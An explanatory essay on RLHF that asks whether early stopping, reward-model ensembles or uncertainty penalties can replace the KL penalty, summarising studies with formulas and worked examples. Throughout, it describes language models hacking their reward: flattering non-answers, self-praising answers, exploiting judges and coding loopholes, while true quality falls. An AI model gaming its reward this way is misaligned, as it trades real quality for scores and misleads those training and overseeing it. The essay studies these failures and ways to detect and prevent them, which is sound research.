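# Can other safeguards against reward hacking replace the KL penalty and allow deeper safety training?

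## What the KL penalty does and what a substitute must do

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it to make chat models more helpful and to make them refuse dangerous requests. People cannot judge every answer that a model writes during training, so a second model, trained on a sample of their judgements, scores the answers. The scores contain errors, and a model that trains on them for long enough learns to exploit those errors. The usual protection is the KL penalty, a deduction from the score that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The penalty applies to good changes as much as to bad ones, and some researchers suspect that it is one reason why safety training leaves much of a model's behaviour unchanged. Several other protections exist, and if one of them worked without the KL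 penalty, developers could let safety training change a model much more.

### From human judgements to a score

RLHF usually runs in three stages, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes. Developers first train a pretrained model to imitate answers that people wrote. Next, people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the picked answer the higher score. In the last stage, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The language model in this stage is called the policy, a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt. A frozen model, usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began, serves as the reference model.

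*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied these stages to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate, the figure was 43%. The comparisons were noisy. Hired labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

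Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B to the same prompt score r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores give 50%, and a 5-point lead for A gives 99.3%. Because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, adding the same number to every score for a prompt changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) concludes that a raw score has no absolute meaning and that the scores of answers unlike those in the comparisons are extrapolation.

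Training maximizes the proxy reward, a stand-in for the gold reward, which is the score that counts as the truth. Outside the laboratory, the gold reward would be people's considered judgement, which costs too much to collect throughout training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They could then measure both rewards at any point in a run. In experiments, the gold reward usually comes from a large model of this kind, and sometimes from people.

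Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's errors. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes the typical result as text that the reward model rates highly although it is poor or unnatural. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) saw this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* when they trained a model to continue book excerpts in a positive tone, using a classifier of Amazon reviews as the reward. The farther they let the model move from its starting point, the higher it scored and the less natural its text became. Even reward that comes directly from people can be exploited if they judge inattentively. The same team's summarization models mostly copied whole sentences, perhaps because some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

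### What the penalty measures

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a prompt x, a policy π and a reference model π<sub>ref</sub> it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where y runs over all possible responses. In words: take the logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become, and average over the responses that the policy now gives. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A response that has become 2.72 times as likely has a log-ratio of 1 nat, and one that has become sixty times as likely has a log-ratio of about 4.1. The average follows the policy's own habits, so a response that the policy has dropped adds almost nothing, while a new favourite that the reference model hardly ever gave adds a great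 deal.

RLHF then looks for the policy that maximizes expected reward minus beta times this divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Beta is the number of points of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the objective is the same when the reward comes from a rule that checks answers, such as a test of whether a sum is right.

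Stiennon and colleagues used the KL penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model saw in training. Ziegler and colleagues relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, since their labellers judged only the style of a continuation. A substitute that only corrects the reward would therefore not replace the penalty's role in keeping answers varied, coherent and on topic.

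Beta values are hard to compare between papers, so describing a penalty as weak is not very informative without the divergence at which the run ended. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* multiplies the reward by one minus beta, so a beta of 0.5 there equals a beta of 1 in the formula above. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a variance of 1 and still found that runs with the same beta could end at quite different divergences. In some experiments, they therefore set a target divergence in nats and adjusted beta by at most 2% per update to hold it.

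### The best policy under the penalty

The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the optimal policy is the reference distribution with every response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by beta:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Zhao gives the short proof. At the optimum, no small shift of probability from one response to another can raise the objective. That holds only if the reward minus beta times the log-ratio is the same for every response. The log-ratio must then equal r/beta plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the formula.

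*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the resulting policy as an updated belief, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A large beta weakens the evidence, so the policy stays near the reference model. As beta shrinks towards zero, the prior matters less, until the policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response that the reference model could produce at all.

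Real training only approximates this. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) computed the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence on a safety task and a summarization task. PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms, fell well short of it at every level of divergence tested. The formula indicates what the objective favours, but a particular run may end somewhere else.

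### One exploit and one safe behaviour

Suppose that for some prompt the reference model gives a certain flattering non-answer 1% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores it 5 points above the alternatives, which all score the same. When the penalty coefficient beta is 1, the non-answer has weight 0.01 × e⁵, or 1.48, against 0.99 for everything else, so the optimal policy gives it 60% of the time. When beta is 5, its weight is only 0.01 × e¹ and the optimal policy gives it 2.7% of the time, so the stronger penalty nearly removes the problem.

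Now suppose that another prompt calls for a safe behaviour, such as breaking off an answer that has begun to give dangerous instructions. The reference model does this 0.1% of the time. The behaviour's true reward is 8 points higher than that of the alternatives, and the reward model scores it correctly. At beta 1 the safe behaviour gets 75% of the probability, but at beta 5 it gets only 0.5%. The penalty that stopped the exploit therefore also prevents nearly all of the improvement.

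| Case | Probability under the reference model | Lead in reward during training | Share at beta 1 | Share at beta 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 1% | 5 | 60% | 2.7% |
| Safe behaviour | 0.1% | 8 | 75% | 0.5% |
| Exploit, 4 points deducted | 1% | 1 | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| Safe behaviour, 4 points deducted by mistake | 0.1% | 4 | 5.2% | 0.2% |

Tuning beta would not help much here. At beta 1, the policy diverges from the reference model by 2.1 nats on the exploit's prompt and 4.6 nats on the safe behaviour's prompt, so any cap on divergence that allows the safe behaviour also allows the exploit. KL divergence depends on how unusual a change is for the reference model, and in this case the useful change is the more unusual one.

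An estimate of where the reward model is unreliable could separate the exploit from the safe behaviour. If developers keep beta at 1 and deduct 4 points from the exploit's reward because its score looks uncertain, its lead falls to 1 and its share to 2.7%, the same as under the strong penalty. The safe behaviour keeps its 75%. If the estimate misses the reward model's error, developers deduct nothing and the exploit's share returns to 60%. The safe behaviour is rarer than the exploit under the reference model, so if the estimate simply treated rare answers as uncertain, developers would deduct points from the safe behaviour too. A 4-point deduction would cut its share to 5.2%.

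The example also shows why a correction that works beside a KL penalty may fail without one. Deducting 4 points from an error of 5 leaves the exploit with a lead of 1, which is harmless at beta 1 but would give the exploit 99.6% of the probability at beta 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a general version, with a formula for the gold reward lost to a faulty proxy in which each response's error enters as the exponential of the error divided by beta. When the penalty is weak, the correction therefore has to cancel the exploit's whole lead rather than just reduce it.

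The KL penalty doesn't guarantee protection against reward hacking either. At beta 5, an exploit with the same 1% starting probability but a lead of 25 points would again reach 60%. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) states that the penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, where huge errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. Developers can also weaken the penalty without changing beta, by periodically making the current policy the new reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) works out that k rounds of this produce, in the ideal case, the same policy as a single run with beta divided by k. Five rounds at beta 5 would bring the original exploit back to 60%.

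### Where the alternatives act

Reward-model ensembles and uncertainty penalties change only the reward term of the objective, so developers can use either with any beta, including zero. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, often so that disagreement lowers the combined score. An uncertainty penalty lowers the score in proportion to its estimated uncertainty, as in the example.

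A separate cost model changes the objective. It is trained to score how harmful a response is, and the policy must maximize reward while keeping expected harm below a limit. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) takes a typical approach, adding such limits to the usual objective and keeping the KL penalty. The limit rules out only what the cost model scores as harmful. A long-winded or flattering answer that the reward model overrates can still meet the limit, and training can exploit the cost model's own errors. Gradient regularization also changes the objective, by adding a term that discourages steep gradients during training.

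Early stopping shortens training and leaves the reward and the objective unchanged. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward first rises and then falls along a regular curve as the policy moves away from its starting point. The fall, during which the proxy reward keeps rising, is overoptimization. Stopping at the peak avoids it, but finding the peak requires measuring the gold reward. Early stopping also keeps the policy close to its starting point, so it is a form of anchoring, which means any limit on how far a policy may move from a reference distribution.

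### What would count as a replacement

Safety alignment is shallow when safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly in the first few tokens (word fragments) of a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in chat models. A weaker KL penalty might let safety training change the later tokens too, so that a model could still recover after a harmful opening. But whether the penalty keeps alignment shallow is contested. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) attributes the problem to a training signal that fades after the early tokens, and a weaker penalty would not supply the missing signal.

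A substitute for the KL penalty must keep the gold reward from falling when the penalty is small or absent. Many safeguards are used in training alongside the penalty, so a good result doesn't show which of the two prevented the hacking. The informative runs set the penalty coefficient beta to zero or close to it and continue long enough that a policy without safeguards would start hacking the reward. They also report a gold reward that was not used in training, because the proxy reward rises during hacking too.

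To allow deeper safety training, a replacement for the KL penalty has to enlarge the divergence budget, which is the number of nats a policy can move from the reference model before the true quality of its outputs falls. A safeguard can keep the gold reward high without enlarging the budget, by slowing the policy down or by deducting so much from every unfamiliar answer that the policy stays close to the reference model. A researcher can tell whether the budget has grown only by measuring the final divergence along with the gold reward.

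A substitute for the KL penalty must be accurate far from its training data. The KL penalty has an advantage because computing it takes only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to a response, and these are available however strange the response is. Ensembles, uncertainty estimates and cost models are learned, commonly from the same kind of data as the reward model they are meant to check. Ziegler and colleagues worried that a policy far from its starting point would produce text unlike anything their reward model had trained on, and in some runs they kept collecting fresh human comparisons as the policy moved. Without fresh data of that kind, a learned safeguard has the most difficulty judging the responses that a weaker KL penalty would newly allow.

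## Stopping training when the gold reward peaks

Developers can replace the KL penalty with early stopping by training on the proxy reward alone, measuring the gold reward at intervals and keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on it. Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments are the main evidence that early stopping can serve the same purpose as the penalty. They also suggest that it would not let a policy move any farther from its starting point than the penalty does.

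### The curve and its peak

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and optimized against smaller proxy reward models in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy wrote n answers to a prompt, and they kept the answer the proxy scored highest. The other was training the policy with PPO. They set the KL penalty to zero in every PPO run except those that tested the penalty itself, so most of their PPO curves come from training without one.

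They plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers costs about 5.9 nats. Two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

R is the gold reward gained since the start. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. A larger a makes the gold reward climb faster, and a larger b makes it turn down sooner. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to answers so unlike the proxy's training data that its scores no longer reflect their quality. They found both formulas by trial and error, but the one for best-of-n, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, still fit when they checked it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

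The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where its slope, a − b log d − b, is zero. That gives log d = a/b − 1, so

$$d^{*}=\exp\!\left(\frac{a}{b}-1\right),\qquad \mathrm{KL}^{*}=(d^{*})^{2}.$$

With a = 1 and b = 0.3, values chosen only for illustration, d* is 10.3 and the gold reward peaks at about 106 nats, after rising by b × d*, or 3.1. Continuing training to 786 nats erases the whole gain.

The curve is nearly flat around its peak. Whatever a and b are, the policy has 95% of the maximum gain at half the peak's divergence and 92% at twice the peak's divergence. A developer who misses the peak by a factor of two therefore loses little gold reward, at least on average.

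### The KL penalty as a way of stopping early

In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty while keeping the policy and the proxy reward model at 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A run with a strong penalty stopped moving at some divergence, and a run without a penalty had the same gold reward when it passed through that divergence. They describe the penalty's effect on the gold reward as akin to early stopping. The penalty did not improve the best gold reward available at each divergence.

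This result supports dropping the KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, so their runs without a KL penalty were still somewhat constrained.

The two methods also produce different policies. At equal divergence and equal gold reward, the penalized runs had the higher proxy reward, possibly because they take many more steps to reach the same divergence and the policy exploits the proxy further during those extra steps. The penalty should beat early stopping if the proxy is almost identical to the gold reward, because more proxy reward per nat would then mean more gold reward per nat.

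Even if the equivalence holds exactly, it doesn't help with deeper safety training. A developer who stops at the peak has removed the KL penalty from the objective, but the gold reward still peaks at 106 nats of divergence, so the model can't diverge any further before the gold reward starts to fall.

In the earlier example, the reference model gives the flattering non-answer 1% of the time and shows the safe behaviour 0.1% of the time, and their reward leads are 5 and 8 points respectively. If training without a penalty passes through the same policies that a gradually weakening penalty would produce, then when the non-answer reaches 10% of responses to its prompt, the safe behaviour has reached only 4.4% of responses to its own prompt. Stopping there limits the exploit but gives up nearly all of the safety gain.

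### What moves the peak

A more accurate reward model does enlarge the budget. The peak depends exponentially on a/b, so a modest fall in b moves it a long way:

| b (with a = 1) | Divergence at the peak | Gold reward gained at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 41 nats | 2.2 |
| 0.30 | 106 nats | 3.1 |
| 0.25 | 403 nats | 5.0 |

In the PPO runs of Gao and colleagues, a single value of a worked for proxies of every size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. A larger policy did not help, since the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

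Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and fit a new reward model to them. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect of k such rounds, assuming that a and b stay the same and the distances d add up. The gold reward would increase by b × d × log k, which would move its peak to k times the distance and therefore k² times the divergence. Four rounds would move a peak at 106 nats to about 1,700. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the rounds become too short. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gains from retraining reward models on updated feedback shrink with each round.

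*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much data a larger KL budget requires. It models optimization as picking the best item from a large pool whose true values follow a bell curve. M comparisons can involve at most 2M items, and the best of 2M random draws lies about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. A policy that moves K nats can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. The attainable gain therefore grows like √min(log M, K), and divergence much beyond log M brings no more benefit. Doubling the useful budget means squaring the number of comparisons, say from 600 to 360,000.

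Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward followed the square root of log M, with an R² of at least 0.947 in every setting. They used best-of-n and reweighted sampled answers, without training a policy. Since reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, their divergence budgets in nats do not apply to it. The slow growth of the logarithm is still discouraging for a developer who hopes to get a much larger budget from more labels alone.

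### Whether newer training runs have the same peak

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. The gold reward was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to those in the dataset. It again rose and then fell during training, and runs with a loose KL constraint often peaked after a quarter of the data. Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted the curves well, but so did his best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in d. The two formulas can give different peaks when extrapolated beyond the data, so predicting the peak from the early part of a run is risky.

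*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports that gold reward rose and then fell when policies were trained on creative writing. The judges used for training were Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the gold judge had 32 billion. Policies were rated in Elo points, which are calculated from pairwise contests, as in chess. One 4-billion-parameter policy, trained with a judge that reasons before its verdict, peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. With a judge of the same size that answers directly, the policy peaked at 961, although that judge was less accurate on a fixed set of stories. The direct judges gave the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how long a policy can train against it before gold reward falls.

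In some runs the gold reward hardly rises above its starting value. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics with no KL penalty. The reward came from a frozen language model that saw each solution but not the correct answer. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose more than 4 percentage points above its starting value, while the judges accepted a growing share of answers. In one pairing, acceptance rose from 68% to nearly 100% as accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so for that policy the problem was the judge's reward. The smaller policy made no detectable gain with either reward. Stopping early in such a run returns a model close to the initial one, which is safe but achieves little.

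A fixed number of nats does not work as a stopping rule either. In Wang's experiments, hacking passed an early threshold at 5 to 7 nats in one pairing and at 14 to 16 in another with a larger policy and a better judge. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output and trained Pythia models of three sizes. At the same low learning rate, the 1-billion- and 6.9-billion-parameter models trained stably, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized. They conclude that the usable budget varies with model size, contrary to what Gao and colleagues saw. They ran each setting only once, however, so some of the difference could be chance. The 1-billion-parameter model did about as well with the bonus set to zero, so the low learning rate was apparently enough to protect that run, perhaps because the policy did not move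 far.

### The difficulty of measuring the gold reward

Outside a synthetic experiment, someone has to pay to measure the gold reward at every checkpoint. This is expensive near the peak, where the curve is flat and neighbouring checkpoints differ little. Separating a 60% win rate from a 58% one by two standard errors takes about 4,800 human comparisons per checkpoint. Thirteen checkpoints would need almost as many comparisons as Stiennon and colleagues used for their summarization work. Wang tested each checkpoint on 200 problems, which gives a standard error of about 3.4 points, nearly as large as the biggest gain in the experiment.

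A stopping rule has to distinguish a real decline from this noise. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping a run after two consecutive falls in its evaluation score and keeping the best checkpoint. In simulations, this rule stopped 99% of the runs with reward hacking and 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule that waited for the training loss to level off stopped only 38% of the hacking runs and a quarter of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off in both. Stopping after a single fall ended many more runs, and waiting for four falls ended almost none. When the score was checked only once every 30% of the way through training, the rule saved less than 1% of the planned computation.

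Zhang and colleagues drew the curves for these tests themselves instead of training a language model. They gave the hacking runs one rise and one fall, so the figures measure how well the rule handles noise on a curve of the expected shape. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some theoretical support for that shape, proving that under certain conditions the true reward has at most one turning point in best-of-n sampling. But that turning point can be a minimum, with the true reward falling before it rises, and a rule based on early falls would then stop too soon.

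A more serious problem is a gold model that shares the proxy's errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) added known biases to a judging model and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on its scores. When the bias was a bonus for answers that praise themselves, the policy scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, against 33.3 for a policy trained without the bias. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model, the biased policy scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5. A developer who used Arena-Hard as the gold reward would have judged the hacked policy better and continued training.

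Gao and colleagues raise the same worry about their own setting, since reward models tend to make similar mistakes. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge agreed with 79% of the preferences implied by Reddit votes on human stories, but they did not show that it remains reliable on stories from heavily trained policies.

Finally, the gold reward is an average over the evaluation prompts, so it barely changes if a policy starts to comply with one rare kind of dangerous request. The problem is worse for deep safety alignment, which aims to make the model recover after a response has begun badly. An evaluation in which every response starts from scratch will seldom include such cases, so the point where the gold reward peaks is weak evidence of when the model recovers best.

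### Stopping signals that need no gold labels

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, derive a signal from the reward model's internal representation of each answer. They train the reward model with an information bottleneck, a term that discourages it from keeping details irrelevant to people's preferences. They then record where the initial policy's answers lie in this representation and measure how far each new answer lies from them, allowing for the natural spread in every direction. If an answer is so distant that fewer than 1% of the initial policy's answers would be expected to lie as far out, it counts as an outlier. The share of outliers stays low early in training and then rises sharply, and a developer can stop at the rise. (Miao and colleagues also penalize the distance directly during training.)

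Across four language models, the answers that GPT-4 identified as hacked were consistently among the outliers. But the method depends on the special reward model, because outliers in an ordinary one did not reliably correspond to hacking. It is also a form of anchoring, since it measures distance from the initial policy's answers. A safe behaviour that the initial policy almost never showed might therefore also look like an outlier.

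Miao and colleagues' results also suggest that safety training may suffer first when helpfulness and harmlessness training share a stopping point. With their reward model and no further regularization, the win rate held up to the end on helpfulness prompts but declined late in training on harmlessness prompts. Stopping when the harmlessness score starts to fall also cuts helpfulness training short, while waiting for the average to fall may allow some hacking on the safety prompts.

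Hacking can also be detected from the training logs. Wang and colleagues gave a language-model agent the prompts, answers, proxy scores and grading rubrics from six runs, but withheld the injected bias and the unbiased score. The agent compared early answers with late ones, formed a guess about the exploit and narrowed down when it had begun. Its best version came within 16 steps of the reference onset in five runs and missed by 82 steps in the sixth, where the exploit had spread gradually. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and giving them the proxy score did not help. Because the agent needs later answers for comparison, it is better suited to choosing among saved checkpoints than to stopping a run as soon as hacking appears. Each run also contained only one planted bias, which is easier to find than the mix of biases in an ordinary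 judge.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) presents a method for predicting, before training begins, the onset of hacking, defined as the first step at which half of the sampled answers are hacks. The onset varied considerably even between repeated runs of the same recipe. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3%, while an estimate from five real runs of the larger model had an error of 23.5%. The tests used coding tasks with known loopholes, where software can recognize a hack, so the method would be harder to apply to flattery or evasive answers.

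Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to order the training tasks, which let training run 96.6% longer before hacking took over. Task performance also improved, without relying on hacks. This comes closer to enlarging the budget than any stopping rule does, but they measured the delay in training steps, so it is unclear how much farther the policy could safely move from the reference model.

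## Ensembles of reward models in a synthetic test

Early stopping does not change where the gold reward peaks. An ensemble of reward models might move the peak farther out, because an exploit that raises one model's score may not raise the others'. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reported the most favourable early results. Its ensembles prevented overoptimization when combined with a very small KL penalty, but not on their own.

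### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste and colleagues scored each answer with k reward models, usually five, and combined the scores R<sub>i</sub> in three ways. The simplest is the mean. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple, lambda, of the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean:

$$\bar R=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=\bar R-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2 .$$

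Suppose an answer deserves a score of 2, and the five models give it 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7. The mean is 3, so the policy still gains a point from one model's error. The worst-case score is 2, which is correct. The variance is 4, so with lambda at 0.5 the variance-weighted score is 1, which is too low. Other patterns of error give different results:

| Scores of the five models | Mean | Worst case | Variance-weighted, lambda 0.5 |
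|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The worst-case rule works as long as one of the five models is accurate. The variance-weighted rule deducts 2 points whether one model is wrong or four are, because the variance is the same. No rule helps when all five models make the same error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that a policy trained on the mean of n reward models approaches the ideal result at a rate of 1/√n, so halving the remaining gap takes four times as many models. But this rate can hold only if the models' errors tend to cancel out.

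Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who reweights the ensemble members to make an answer look as bad as possible, but who pays beta for every nat by which the weights depart from equality. The resulting score is

$$\tilde R=-\beta\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-R_i/\beta}\Big).$$

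The formula gives the mean when beta is very large and approaches the lowest score as beta approaches zero. In between, the variance-weighted rule with lambda equal to 1/(2β) approximates the formula, and matches it exactly if the scores follow a bell curve. For the scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7 at beta 1, the formula gives 2.2 and the variance-weighted rule gives 1. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the members could justify a score lower than any member's.

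For simplicity, they use the same beta for the adversary and the KL penalty, but note that the two can differ. If they are equal, a weaker KL penalty requires more pessimism. At a beta of 0.01, lambda would be 50, and the variance-weighted rule would score the example answer at −197, while the exact formula gives 2.0. With no KL penalty, only the worst-case rule remains, and it is safe only if, for every answer the policy can find, at least one ensemble member does not overrate it. Coste and colleagues mostly set lambda to 0.5 and found that results changed little over a reasonable range. A precise lambda would be of limited use with five members anyway, since Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of the estimated variance at about 71%.

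### How Coste and colleagues built the test

The experiment applied the gold-reward method of Gao and colleagues to open models. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. It wrote pairs of answers to instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating RLHF. A reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better answer in each pair and later supplied the gold reward. The proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 46,000 instructions. In the main runs, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers. The proxies then agreed with 60% to 75% of the labels in a validation set.

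All five members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained network and used the same comparisons, including the same reversed labels. They differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. Any error inherited from the network or learned from the labels could therefore appear in all five. Random reversals are also easier for an ensemble to handle than real labelling errors, because people who share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, skew every member in the same direction. Ensembles did less well on human preference data.

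The random seed alone still made a considerable difference. In best-of-n sampling, the member with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. A developer could not have used validation loss to pick the member that avoided overoptimization, so an ensemble is useful partly because it protects against an unlucky seed. Ensembles of four or five members did noticeably better than ensembles of three, with little difference between four and five.

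### Best-of-n sampling

Coste and colleagues took the best of up to 12,500 answers, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With proxies of 44 million parameters, the worst-case and variance-weighted rules led to no overoptimization, with or without label noise, but the mean led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

With noisy labels, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than the average for a single reward model. Reward scores have no fixed zero, so win rates are a better measure, and they show a more modest advantage. The variance-weighted ensemble's choice had the higher gold score on 58% of prompts with noisy labels and 57% without. With proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, its win rate was 74%, but the plain mean also reached 72%.

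Best-of-n is an easy test for an ensemble because every candidate answer comes from the unchanged starting policy, which also generated the answers in the reward models' training data. The ensemble therefore only has to score familiar kinds of text. Without label noise, Coste and colleagues had difficulty observing overoptimization in best-of-n even with a single reward model.

Best-of-n also limits how common an exploit can become. If the starting policy gives an answer with probability p, that answer appears among n samples with probability at most n × p. At n = 12,500, an exploit with a one-in-a-million chance can therefore make up at most 1.25% of the outputs, however highly the reward models score it. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a matching general bound for the Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL divergence and,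 at one extreme, measures the largest increase in any answer's probability. At that extreme the bound tends to log n, which is 9.4 nats here. The KL figure of 8.4 nats is also only an upper bound, since *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes examples in which the true divergence levels off as n grows.

Reinforcement learning has no such cap. Each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced, so a one-in-a-million exploit can become the policy's only answer to a prompt, at a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the initial policy. Making a rare safe behaviour common would need the same kind of change. Best-of-n can't produce either change, so an ensemble's success with best-of-n is weak evidence about whether it would stop the exploit during reinforcement learning.

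In one example, Coste and colleagues asked which airport is closest to Seattle. With a single reward model, best-of-n returned one slightly garbled sentence, while the policy trained with PPO wrote a long paragraph that kept repeating that the airport was a major hub.

### Reinforcement learning with and without the penalty

The PPO runs lasted 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and variance-weighted rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it, and they finished with a higher gold reward than the mean or a single reward model. These runs directly test whether an ensemble can replace the KL penalty, and it can do so only partly. In a later AlpacaFarm test with different models, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also reports overoptimization with the worst-case rule.

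With a KL penalty weight of 0.01, both conservative rules prevented overoptimization without a notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced gold reward. The conservative rules matched or beat a single reward model at every weight tested, and their advantage was largest at small weights.

The choice of rule mattered more in PPO than in best-of-n. With noisy labels and proxies of 7 million parameters, the policy trained on the mean beat the policies trained on single reward models only 51% of the time. The worst-case rule won 58% of the time and the variance-weighted rule 59%. With the largest proxies, the mean won 56% and the variance-weighted rule 63%. Ensembles that need less compute may do as well. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one network with three scoring layers matched three separate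 reward models.

Coste and colleagues extended some runs with noisy labels to 10,000 steps, and the gold reward with conservative ensembles stayed close to its best level. They conclude that ensembles remove the need for early stopping. However, those runs kept the 0.01 KL penalty, so the gold reward may have stayed flat only because the policy had stopped moving away from the initial model. In that case, the extra steps did not test the ensembles at greater distances from that model.

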